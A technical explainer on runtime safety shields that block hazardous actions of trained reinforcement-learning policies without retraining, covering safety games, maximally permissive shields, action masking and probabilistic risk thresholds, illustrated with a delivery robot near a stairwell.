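# Runtime safety shields that block newly identified hazardous actions without retraining

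## Background: a trained policy, a late-discovered hazard and a layer that blocks actions

A runtime safety shield is a layer of software between a trained decision-maker and the machine it controls. It checks each action before the machine carries it out, lets the safe ones through, and blocks or replaces the others. Researchers have built shields for game-playing agents, robots and self-driving cars, mostly where the behaviour comes from machine learning and nobody can prove it safe on its own.

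The rule that a shield enforces is separate from the trained component. If someone discovers a hazard after the system is in use, an engineer can therefore change the rule without retraining the component.

### What a policy learns

The trained component usually comes from reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. At each step the system is in some state (for a mobile robot, its position) and takes an action (a move), which leads to a new state and a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that picks the action in each state. The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition.

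Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define the return as

$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to how long it takes to arrive. With a discount below 1, a short route to a reward beats a long one.

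A policy trained on reward avoids a harm only if the harm lowered its return during training, or if the high-reward routes happened to lie elsewhere. A good return is weak evidence of safety even when the hazard was there from the start. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a slippery grid world with lava beside the path as a demonstration. An agent trained there without a shield settled at a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. When a hazard appears only after training, the policy has not even had experience of it to learn from.

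### The delivery robot

In a small example, a delivery robot must get from S to G. The corridor S-A-B-G takes three moves, and the detour S-C-D-E-F-G takes five. A stairwell, X, is next to B.

| Position | Where the next move can lead |
|---|---|
| S (start) | A or C |
| A | S or B |
| B | G or X; the robot does not control which |
| C | S or D |
| D | C or E |
| E | D or F |
| F | E or G |
| G (goal) | the run ends |
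| X (stairwell) | the run ends |

The robot must move at every step. It can turn back anywhere along either route except at B, where the floor slopes and can carry it into X whatever it does. Reaching G gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9, so a delivery on the $k$-th move is worth $0.9^k$, which is about 0.729 by the corridor and 0.590 by the detour.

During training, a cover closed the stairwell, and a robot at B always went on to G. The policy therefore learned to go from S to A to B to G, which was correct at the time. Maintenance staff have since removed the cover, but the policy has not changed and still sends the robot to B. At B it is too late to avoid the danger. The last position where a different choice helps is A, one move earlier.

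### Retraining or blocking

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, divides work on safe reinforcement learning into three approaches: shaping the reward so that the agent prefers safe actions, adding a separate cost function, and blocking unsafe actions at runtime. The first two require retraining to handle a hazard discovered late.

The engineer can change the reward by subtracting a penalty $c$ whenever the robot enters X, and then retrain the policy. If the slide happens on one crossing in a hundred, the corridor is now worth $0.729\times(0.99-0.01c)$ and the detour is still worth 0.590, so the best policy changes route only if $c$ is greater than 18. With a penalty of 10, the robot keeps using the corridor and falls down the stairs about once in every hundred deliveries, even though the training has worked as designed. A penalty only weighs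 the harm against the reward, so whoever sets it has to know, or guess, how likely the harm is.

Constrained training replaces the penalty with a limit. In the usual formulation, which *CSPO* (2026) sets out, each hazard has a cost function and a limit $d$, and training looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected discounted cost satisfies $J_c(\pi)\le d$. A limit is easier to reason about, but it applies to an average over many runs. If entering X costs 1, the corridor has an expected discounted cost of $0.729\times 0.01$, or about 0.007, and any limit above that allows the robot to use the corridor. The algorithms also meet the limit only approximately. For example, constrained policy optimization, one of the methods in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), restricts how far the policy may change at each update and solves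 an approximation of the constrained problem.

Either kind of retraining needs experience of the hazard, either from a simulator that includes an open stairwell or from a real robot falling down one. The new policy then needs testing everywhere, since retraining can alter behaviour unrelated to stairs. During retraining and testing, the operator has to park the robot or accept the risk. The benefit of retraining is that the new policy takes the hazard into account from the first move and turns towards C at S.

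Blocking is much quicker. The engineer writes the rule "never enter X", a program works out which actions could make a violation unavoidable, and the shield stops the move from A to B. For nine positions, the computation takes no noticeable time. Blocking also gives a different kind of guarantee. If the description of the building is right and the robot starts from a position where it can still avoid X, it never enters X, however bad the policy is.

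The main difficulty with shields is that they usually require the engineer to know how the environment behaves wherever safety is at stake. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this requirement as seldom met in practice. A realistic model may also have so many states that the shield is hard to compute. Finally, the policy may perform badly once the shield blocks an action it relies on.

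Much of the published evidence for shields comes from agents that trained with the shield already in place. In one demonstration in the *Communications* overview, a drone delivers packages while a second drone, modelled as an adversary, tries to hit it. Over five runs, the shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and ended with a similar reward. These results show that an agent can learn well with a shield in place, but a policy that finished training before the rule existed has had no chance to adapt to it.

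An operator can use both approaches, adding a shield to keep the robot out of the stairwell this afternoon and retraining the policy over the following weeks.

### The parts of a shield

Formally, a shield is a function that assigns a set of allowed actions to each state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as $\nabla: S\to 2^A$ and requires the shielded policy to choose only actions in $\nabla(s)$ and to keep the original policy's choice $\pi(s)$ whenever it is in $\nabla(s)$. Without the second condition, a shield could override even allowed choices and control the robot itself.

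For the delivery robot, $\nabla(A)=\{S\}$, so the only move the shield allows from A is back to the start, S. At S and at every position on the detour, the shield allows every move. When the policy proposes moving from A to B, the shield sends the robot to S instead. Each such change to the policy's action is called an intervention.

To compute $\nabla$, an engineer needs a safety rule and a model. The safety rule, or specification, is a machine-checkable statement of what must never happen. The model describes the states, the actions and everything the environment may do in response. It can leave out details that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or the address on the parcel. But Alshiekh and colleagues require it to be conservative with respect to the real environment, so that it includes every real danger. If the robot's model still had B always leading to G, as it did when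 the cover was in place, the shield would permit every action, even though its proof would be correct for that model.

The shield also needs a fallback, which is the action, controller or planner that takes over when the shield blocks a proposal. At A, only one action remains, so the shield uses it. Where several remain, the shield can use the one most like the original proposal, or the policy's second-ranked action if the policy ranks its actions. Designers usually fix an emergency response in advance, such as braking or landing, in case the system reaches a state with no safe action. The delivery robot cannot wait, so braking is not an option for it.

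A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. Before the choice, it supplies an action mask, a list marking each action in the current state as allowed or blocked, and the policy picks from the allowed actions. After the choice, it inspects the proposed action and overwrites it if necessary. Masking leaves the final decision with the policy but requires one that can take a mask as input. Overwriting works with anything that outputs actions, so it is easier to add to a finished policy.

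Some shields, called formal shields, come with a proof. A program computes them from an explicit model and rule, and the proof covers every behaviour in that model. A learned safety filter instead uses a trained model to identify what is dangerous. Control engineers and roboticists tend to call both "safety filters".

### Safety and liveness

"Never enter X" and "eventually reach G" are different kinds of rule, and what blocking can achieve depends on which kind is being enforced.

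Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the distinction its modern form, building on work by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states (repeating the last state if the run stops) and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property says that something bad never happens. If a run $\sigma$ violates it, there is a finite opening stretch of the run, $\sigma_i$, after which no continuation $\beta$ can put things right:

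$$\sigma\notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall\beta:\ \sigma_i\beta\notin P$$

A liveness property says that something good eventually happens. There, every finite opening stretch $\alpha$ still has some continuation that satisfies the property:

$$\forall\alpha\;\exists\beta:\ \alpha\beta\in P$$

Once the shield blocks the move to B, the trained policy sends the robot back and forth between S and A. This keeps the stairwell rule. Even after a thousand trips, it has not yet broken "eventually reach G" either, because the robot might still reach G later. A robot at the bottom of the stairs, however, has already broken the stairwell rule, and one can point to the move that broke it.

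Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The robot's task combines the safety property of not entering X on the way to G with the liveness property of reaching G. A shield that only blocks actions enforces the safety property. In 2000, Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* showed that a mechanism that watches a run step by step, and stops it when the next step would break the rule, can enforce only safety properties. Essentially the same limit applies if the mechanism substitutes an acceptable step, as a shield does.

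Schneider's result applies to monitors with no information about the future, but a shield has a model, which helps a little. The shield can block actions that would make delivery impossible, such as draining the battery too low to finish the trip. If the agent is also certain to try every remaining action eventually, it will deliver. A finished policy that always makes the same choice in the same state may never try the other actions, so delivery isn't guaranteed. The shield would then have to force particular moves, and it is hard to say when it should start, since the policy might have delivered on its own a little later.

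Adding a deadline often solves this problem in practice. "Reach G within twenty moves" is a safety property, because if the agent has not reached G by the twentieth move, nothing it does later can undo the violation. However, Schneider notes that a monitor that works by halting a program can enforce a limit counted in execution steps but not one counted in seconds, because halting the program does not stop the clock.

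### Where the idea comes from

Control theorists developed a theory of controllers that only forbid events well before anyone attached one to a learning agent. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, reduced the design of such a controller to finding the largest set of event sequences that is both legal and achievable. They called an event controllable if the controller can disable it, which excludes events like a machine breaking down. In the robot's case, the controller can disable the move from A to B but not the slide from B to X.

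*The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a 1989 survey by Ramadge and Wonham, describes a cat and a mouse in a five-room maze. A supervisor can shut every door except one. It has to keep the animals from being in the same room and always leave them a way home, while allowing them as much freedom as possible. The solution is to lock each animal in its room whenever the other goes out.

According to Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, early responses to the theory ranged from indifference to hostility, and one anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". The third journal to consider the main paper accepted it.

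The Simplex architecture was developed for factories that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, proposed running a trusted safety controller beside the new one, ready to take over if the new one led the plant towards damage. They let audiences insert bugs of their choice into the software balancing an inverted pendulum, and the safeguards kept the control from degrading. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, cites the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle, since its sophisticated flight controller should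 stay within the limits that a simpler one, derived from the Boeing 747, can handle. Simplex lets engineers change the complex controller while the safeguard stays fixed, whereas a late-discovered hazard calls for a new safeguard around an unchanged controller.

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the word "shield" in work on hardware too complex to verify. Its example is a traffic-light controller at a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The controller's full logic may involve car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, but the shield enforces three rules: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without an all-red phase. The shield works with any controller, and this independence later makes it possible to change a rule without changing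 the policy.

Bloem and colleagues assumed that the design would nearly always obey the rules and the shield would correct an occasional lapse. That assumption carries over less well to the delivery robot, whose policy proposes the forbidden move every time it reaches A.

Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2017, and Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related method in 2018 using a theorem prover. Early applications were mostly computer games, and robots and driving came later. In this work, an engineer typically fixes the rule before training begins. More recent systems relax this requirement. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents one that repairs its own specification during operation and computes an updated shield from it.

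## How a formal shield works out which actions are safe

The delivery robot's shield blocks the move from A to B because of what can happen one step later. To find such moves, a program has to check for every state whether the robot could still follow the rule if everything outside its control went wrong.

Computer scientists treat this as a game between two players. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) defines the game on a finite graph of states. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the set $T(s,a)$ contains every state that could come next. In each turn, the controller (here, the robot) picks an action, and the environment then picks the next state from $T(s,a)$. In a safety game, the environment wins as soon as play reaches a state that violates the rule, and the controller wins if that never happens.

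Treating the environment as an opponent covers every case, because a plan that keeps the robot safe against the worst possible choice at every step also keeps it safe when outcomes depend on chance. To turn a Markov decision process into a game, the engineer deletes the probabilities and keeps only the list of possible outcomes, so a one-in-a-million slide counts as much as a likely one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that this can be too conservative, and some shields allow a stated amount of risk instead.

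From any state in the game, either the controller can keep the rule forever or the environment can force a violation in a finite number of moves. *Games on Graphs* (2024) gives the proof for reachability games, in which one player tries to reach a target. The proof also covers safety games, because a safety game is a reachability game seen from the other player's side. The states where the controller wins make up the safe region. The rest are dangerous, including some, like B, where nothing bad has happened yet.

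### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Following every possible future forwards would never end, so the standard algorithm works backwards:

1. Mark every state that violates the rule as dangerous.
2. Look at each unmarked state. If every action there has at least one possible outcome in a marked state, mark it too.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass marks nothing new.

For the delivery robot, rule 1 is "never enter X", so the algorithm starts by marking X. The next pass marks B, where the floor can carry the robot into X no matter what the robot does. A has a move into B but also one back to S, so it stays unmarked. S, C, D, E and F all have moves that avoid the marked states. G, where the run ends, also stays unmarked because the model treats it as a state that repeats forever. Another pass adds nothing, so the algorithm stops with X and B marked. The unmarked states, S, A, C, D,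 E, F and G, form the safe region $W$.

The shield then allows exactly those actions whose every outcome lies in the safe region:

$$\nabla(s)=\{a : T(s,a)\subseteq W\}$$

Only the move from A to B fails this test.

The marking can spread back more than one step. If a one-way door at A stopped the robot from turning round, its only move from A would be to B. The algorithm would then mark A as well, and the shield would have to block the move from S to A. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* works through a grid in which wind can push a delivery drone into a building, and the marking continues for three rounds. Some of the marked cells are three moves from a collision, but once the drone enters one, the wind can cause a crash whatever the drone does.

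### The same computation as a fixpoint

The literature usually describes the safe region with an operator called the controllable predecessor. For a set of states $Y$, it returns the states from which the controller has some action that leads into $Y$ whatever the environment does:

$$\mathrm{CPre}(Y)=\{s : \exists a\ \forall s'\in T(s,a),\ s'\in Y\}$$

*Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) uses a version of this operator for safety games. Let $K$ be the set of states that do not themselves violate the rule. The algorithm starts from $Y_0=K$ and repeats

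$$Y_{i+1}=K\cap \mathrm{CPre}(Y_i)$$

until the set stops changing. *GenSys* (2021), which presents a tool for this kind of computation, explains what the intermediate sets mean: from any state in $Y_i$, the controller can keep the rule for at least $i$ more steps. In the example, $Y_0$ contains every position except X, $Y_1$ loses B as well, and $Y_2$ equals $Y_1$.

The sets can only shrink, so in a finite model they must settle. The result is the greatest fixpoint, meaning the largest set that satisfies $W=K\cap\mathrm{CPre}(W)$, and the usual notation is

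$$W=\nu Y.\ K\cap \mathrm{CPre}(Y)$$

The shield needs the greatest solution because the empty set also satisfies the equation. A shield built on the empty set would obey the rule only by blocking every action.

A simple program that rescans the whole graph on each pass may need almost as many passes as there are states. A better one keeps a list of newly dangerous states. For each state on the list, it traces the incoming transitions backward and crosses out the actions that could lead to that state. When a state has no actions left, the program adds it to the list. Cano and colleagues point out that this process must finish because the program can cross out each action in each state only once.

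The running time therefore grows in proportion to the size of the graph. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, gives the bound as $O(|S|\cdot|A|)$ for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. Where one action can have many outcomes, the number of transitions $m$ is a more informative measure, and *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) gives a bound of $O(m)$. All this computation happens before the shield goes into use. While the robot is moving, the shield only looks up the current state in a table. If the rule changes, a new table must be computed.

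### Rules that depend on the past

The rule "never enter X" depends only on where the robot is, but many rules also depend on what happened earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

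The safety of switching the valve depends on both the water level and how recently the valve last moved. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore translate the rule into an automaton, a small machine whose state records the valve's recent history, and combine it with the model of the tank. The combined game has 602 states (6 automaton states times 100 water levels, plus 2 special states), and the backward computation runs on it as before. The resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and 6 litres could flow in during that time while nothing flows out.

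One of the special states represents a violation. The other, which the paper calls the paradise state, represents behaviour that the model rules out, such as 3 litres arriving in one second. Reaching paradise counts as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work in environments that match its model. The drawback is that once the real tank has behaved in a way the model rules out, the shield treats every action as safe. An engineer could use this mismatch to trigger an alarm, since it shows that the model is wrong.

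Rules about speed need memory as well. A car one metre from a wall is safe if parked but not if travelling fast. If the model stores only positions, the shield has to compare successive positions to work out the speed. Cano and colleagues show that a rule about speed needs one remembered position, a rule about acceleration needs two and a rule about jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) needs three. A rule of order $k$ needs $k$ remembered states, and they prove that in general no shield can enforce such a rule with fewer. The worst-case complexity rises to $O(|S|^{k+1}\cdot|A|)$. They reduce the computation in practice by solving the game for position first, then for speed, then for acceleration, and discarding at each stage the histories from which safety can no longer be guaranteed.

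### Why there is only one maximally permissive shield

Many shields would keep the robot out of the stairwell, including one that also blocks the move from S to A. The backward computation produces a maximally permissive shield, which allows every action that any correct shield could allow.

If a shield allows an action that might lead outside $W$, the environment can choose that outcome and then force a violation. Every correct shield must therefore choose its allowed actions from $\nabla(s)$. The shield $\nabla$ is itself correct, because each state in $W$ has at least one allowed action and all the allowed actions lead back into $W$. It is the only correct shield that contains every other correct shield, because any two such shields would have to contain each other.

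Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz proved this result in *Permissive strategies*. They also proved a converse, that any game with a most permissive winning strategy is essentially a safety game. The delivery robot shows why a liveness rule such as "eventually reach G" has no most permissive shield. One controller might let the robot go back and forth between S and A five times before sending it round the detour. Another might allow six times, which is more permissive, and a third might allow seven. A controller with no limit would also let the robot go back and forth forever, in which case the parcel would never arrive. A designer therefore has to choose a cut-off.

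Bernet and colleagues wanted permissive strategies for practical reasons. If a fault temporarily prevents a controller from making one choice, a permissive strategy may allow another. It also leaves engineers more room to refine the controller later.

A maximally permissive shield intervenes as little as the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this by constructing, for any blocked action, an environment that fits both the model and everything the system has observed so far. In that environment, taking the action creates some chance of a violation, and no later behaviour can remove that chance. The shield cannot rule out that environment, so it has to block the action.

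A shield's interventions are minimal only relative to its model, though. If the floor at B were level, a shield whose model included the slope would still block the move. A coarse model that groups safe and unsafe situations together will block more than a detailed one. Even minimal intervention can greatly reduce performance, since blocking a single move is enough to stop the delivery robot's policy from delivering.

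### Masking actions or replacing them

Once the program has computed $\nabla$, the shield can apply it before or after the policy chooses. Pre-shielding gives the policy an action mask. Let $m(a,s)$ be 1 if the shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 if it does not. If the policy normally chooses $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, the masked policy chooses it with probability

$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{m(a,s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_b m(b,s)\,\pi(b\mid s)}$$

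The numerator removes the blocked actions, and the denominator rescales the others so that they add up to 1. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the shield blocks the first, the other two rise to about 0.67 and 0.33, so the second is still twice as likely as the third.

In a neural network, the masking happens before the probabilities are calculated. The network gives each action a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to set the logits of blocked actions to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so softmax gives blocked actions a probability of 0 and rescales the others to add up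 to 1.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that masking an action during training makes the gradient for its logit zero, so that training step does not adjust the logit directly. Once training is finished, the policy no longer updates, and the mask only changes which actions are available.

Post-shielding leaves the policy alone and checks its choice afterwards:

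$$\sigma(s,a)=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } a\in\nabla(s)\\ f(s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the fallback, which must return an allowed action. The library in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* lets the user choose the fallback. One option picks the allowed action with the highest Q-value, which is the policy's estimate of the return from taking that action.

Post-shielding is the easier of the two to add to a finished policy. Masking such a policy can fail if the policy gives every allowed action a probability of 0. If the delivery robot's policy is stored as a table with one action per state, it gives the move to B a probability of 1 and the move to S a probability of 0. The formula then divides 0 by 0, and the shield has to supply a replacement action anyway.

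In other cases, masking and post-shielding can behave identically. If a policy samples its actions and a post-shield makes it resample until it draws an allowed one, each action has the same probability as under masking. If a policy always takes its highest-ranked action, masking selects the same action as a post-shield that falls back to the highest-ranked allowed action.

When post-shielding overrules a policy that is still learning, the trainer needs a way to score the rejected proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two methods. The trainer can punish the unsafe proposal or give it the reward that the replacement action earned. With the second method, the policy may learn to propose unsafe actions freely, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Punishment does not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions either, so the shield has to stay on after training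 with both methods.

### What the experiments found

The first experiments with shielded reinforcement learning were small. Alshiekh and colleagues reported most of them in 2017, and the 2018 conference version replaced the submarine game Seaquest with a maze modelled on Pac-Man.

| Task | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | Do not hit walls or stay on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 seconds | The shielded agent avoided the negative rewards that unshielded agents received |
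| Robot on a 15×9 grid | Do not hit walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Only one version of the shielded agent found the best path |
| Car driving round a block | Do not hit walls | 2 seconds | The shielded car never crashed; the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
| Water tank | Do not overflow, run dry or switch the valve too soon | Under 1 second | Both agents found the best policy, the shielded one much sooner |
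| Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not too early without divers | Not given | The shield prevented violations and did not change performance |
| Pac-Man maze | Do not hit the ghost | Under 7 seconds | The shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode |

On the 15×9 grid, the researchers tested four versions of the post-shielded agent. They varied whether the agent proposed one action or ranked three, and whether training punished it when the shield overruled a proposal. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best path. The other three learned worse routes, although the shield kept them all safe.

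*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides more recent evidence from a demonstration with two drones flying over a grid that contains buildings. The learning drone gets a reward for reaching its target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step. The researchers trained it using a pre-shield and a standard algorithm that accepts action masks. The shielded agent learned faster, and they attribute this to the shield handling the hard part of the task, which is avoiding the second drone, so the agent only has to learn the delivery route.

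The results favoured the shield more strongly in a similar test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. The shielded agent learned to do this quickly, while the unshielded agent never found a good way to avoid the adversary, and its reward stayed low throughout training.

The proof already implies that there will be no collisions in these tests, because the simulators follow the same rules as the models from which the researchers computed the shields. The experiments provide evidence about how agents learn under a shield, but they don't test whether anyone can write an equally accurate model of a real building.

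### How large a model can be

The running time is proportional to the size of the model, and each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states. Thirty such features give about a billion states. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best current methods can handle environments with billions of states, and real applications may need far more.

Leaving out whatever does not affect safety shrinks the model the most. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) did this for Pac-Man in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. A full model records whether the player has collected each reward in the maze, which doubles the number of states for every reward. But a collision with a ghost depends only on where the player and the ghosts are. In their experiments, keeping only the safety-relevant information made the models at least ten orders of magnitude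 smaller.

Everyday tools fall well short of the record figures. The library in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* stores every state individually, which its developers say limits it to small state spaces. Cano and colleagues tested their method on a laptop with a 60-second timeout, using the example of a car on a grid. On a grid of about 65,000 positions, with limits on speed, acceleration and two higher derivatives, their stage-by-stage method finished in 24 seconds and used 883 megabytes of memory. The method that solves for all the limits at once ran out of time. When they let the car go faster and loosened the limits, so that the early stages could no longer discard any states, both methods ran out of time.

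Several tools try to avoid listing every state. *GenSys* describes sets of states with logical formulas, so it can handle infinite models, although the computation may then never finish. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) divides a continuous space into cells and solves the safety game on the cells. It estimates some transitions by simulation, so its result depends on how well the samples cover the real behaviour. Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so the tool can compress the table of allowed actions into a much smaller decision tree. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the problem into smaller models that exchange information and computes their shields in parallel.

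## Shields that allow a stated amount of risk

An absolute shield ignores how unlikely a violation is, so it sometimes blocks every action. Suppose that on each move, the delivery robot had a one-in-a-million chance of a steering failure that would send it down the stairs from anywhere on the floor. X would then be a possible outcome of every move. The backward computation would mark every position except G as dangerous, and the shield would have to block every move.

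*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives sensors and actuators as the typical case for probabilistic shields, because they seldom fail but a failure can be catastrophic. A model that omits these failures is too optimistic, while one that lets an opponent trigger them at will is too pessimistic to be useful. A probabilistic shield uses a model that includes the failure probabilities, and blocks an action only if its risk is above a stated threshold.

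### How the shield scores an action

An action's score is the probability of a violation within the next $h$ steps if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The number $h$ is called the horizon. Without a horizon, a small risk that recurs at every step adds up to near certainty, and every action fails the test. A designer can set $h$ to the mission length, the battery life or the time a safety procedure needs.

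Let $P(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, and let $v_k(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within $k$ steps from $s$. If $s$ itself violates the rule, $v_k(s)=1$ for every $k$. For all other states, $v_0(s)=0$ and

$$r_k(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{k-1}(s'),\qquad v_k(s)=\min_a r_k(s,a)$$

A program computes $v_1$ from $v_0$, then $v_2$ from $v_1$, and so on up to the horizon. The running time is proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and $h$. The shield then allows the actions whose score is within the threshold $\varepsilon$:

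$$\nabla(s)=\{a : r_h(s,a)\le\varepsilon\}$$

The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* allows the least risky actions if no action passes its check. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows any action whose score is within a fixed margin of the best score. It also learns the transition probabilities during use.

Jansen and colleagues (2018) used a relative threshold. Their shield allows an action if $\delta\cdot r(s,a)\le v(s)$, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. *Towards Responsible AI* gives an example in which $\delta=1/2$ and the safest behaviour has a 10% chance of a violation, so any action with a chance of up to 20% passes. At least one action always passes. But where the safest action carries no risk, the test blocks every risky action for any $\delta$ above 0, as an absolute shield would.

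### The delivery robot with a 5% threshold

Suppose the robot slides into X on 2% of its crossings of B. Then $v_1(B)=0.02$, and $v_k(S)=0$ because the robot can always avoid B. With a horizon of at least two steps, the move from A to B scores 0.02 and the move back to S scores 0. A 5% threshold allows both moves, so the policy can use its corridor again, while a 1% threshold blocks the move to B.

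With a horizon of one step, the crossing would score 0 despite the danger, because the fall happens on the second step. Jansen and colleagues also found that their horizon could be too short in Pac-Man, where their shield looked ten steps ahead. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of training games won from 4% to 84%. In the largest, with four ghosts, the shield improved the score, but the agent won no games with or without it, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from encircling the player.

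The 5% threshold looks cautious for a single delivery, but over 50 deliveries the chance of at least one fall is

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 0.64$$

The shield has worked as designed, since the chance of a fall on each crossing was well under 5%. If the operator wanted no more than a 5% chance of a fall over all 50 deliveries, the robot could cross only twice, because two crossings carry a 4.0% chance of a fall and three carry 5.9%.

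A longer horizon does not solve this. Even if the model covers all 50 deliveries, each action is scored as if the robot will behave as safely as possible afterwards, which here means always taking the detour. Each crossing, including the fiftieth, therefore scores 2%.

### What to do about risks already taken

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* poses the problem as a thought experiment. An agent must keep its chance of reaching a bad state within four steps to at most 10%, and it stays within this limit if it takes a certain risky action at most once. The question is whether the shield should allow the action again after the agent has taken it once without harm.

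The article considers three policies, which would work out as follows for the delivery robot with a limit of 5% over 50 deliveries.

| Policy on past risk | Crossings allowed | Chance of a fall | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 50 | 64% | The robot can exceed the limit |
| Count it | 2 | 4% | Tends to be conservative and hard to compute |
| Never allow the risky action | 0 | 0% | In other models, can block every action even though a safe policy exists |

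The article favours ignoring past risk, which extends the principle behind absolute shields of allowing any action that leaves it possible to satisfy the rule. This is partly reasonable, because a robot that has crossed twice without falling is undamaged, and its third crossing is no more dangerous than its first. But the operator set the limit before the first delivery, when nobody knew which robots would fall. If a thousand robots each made 50 deliveries, about 640 would fall at some point under a shield that ignores past risk, and about 40 under one that counts it.

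Shields can keep total risk within a limit in several ways. The system in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up the safety cost so far and tightens the limit on each action as the budget runs down. *RECREG* (2026) gives each step its own risk budget and proves that if these budgets add up to no more than the overall limit, the whole run stays within it, provided a backup policy meets the limit from the start. The proof uses the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. How the designer divides the budget strongly affects what the robot can do. For example, dividing 5% equally among 50 deliveries gives each one 0.1%, which is too little for the robot ever to cross, while giving 2% to each of the first two allows two crossings.

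Another approach lets the agent manage the risk budget. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds the remaining risk to the state, and the agent chooses how to divide it among the possible next states. The agent provably stays within the overall limit during and after training. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does something similar without a model of the environment. It uses a learned estimate of future cost, so its guarantee depends on that estimate's accuracy. Both methods train the policy with the budget as an input, so neither suits a policy that has already finished training.

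### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, asked what a shield can guarantee for an arbitrary policy. Their shields take the whole history of the run into account, along with the policy's proposed choice, which may be a set of probabilities over several actions. They define two properties for an overall limit $\nu$:

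- **Strong safety:** whatever the policy, the shielded policy reaches a bad state with probability at most $\nu$.
- **Strong permissiveness:** the shield never changes a policy that already meets the limit.

When $\nu=0$, the absolute shield has both properties. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield has both.

Two policies can each meet a risk limit while a policy that combines their risky choices exceeds it. For example, suppose a coin toss sends a robot to a left or a right room, each with one safe exit and one fatal exit, and the robot's probability of being destroyed must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the fatal exit only in the left room meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only in the right room. A policy that takes the fatal exit in both rooms always destroys the robot.

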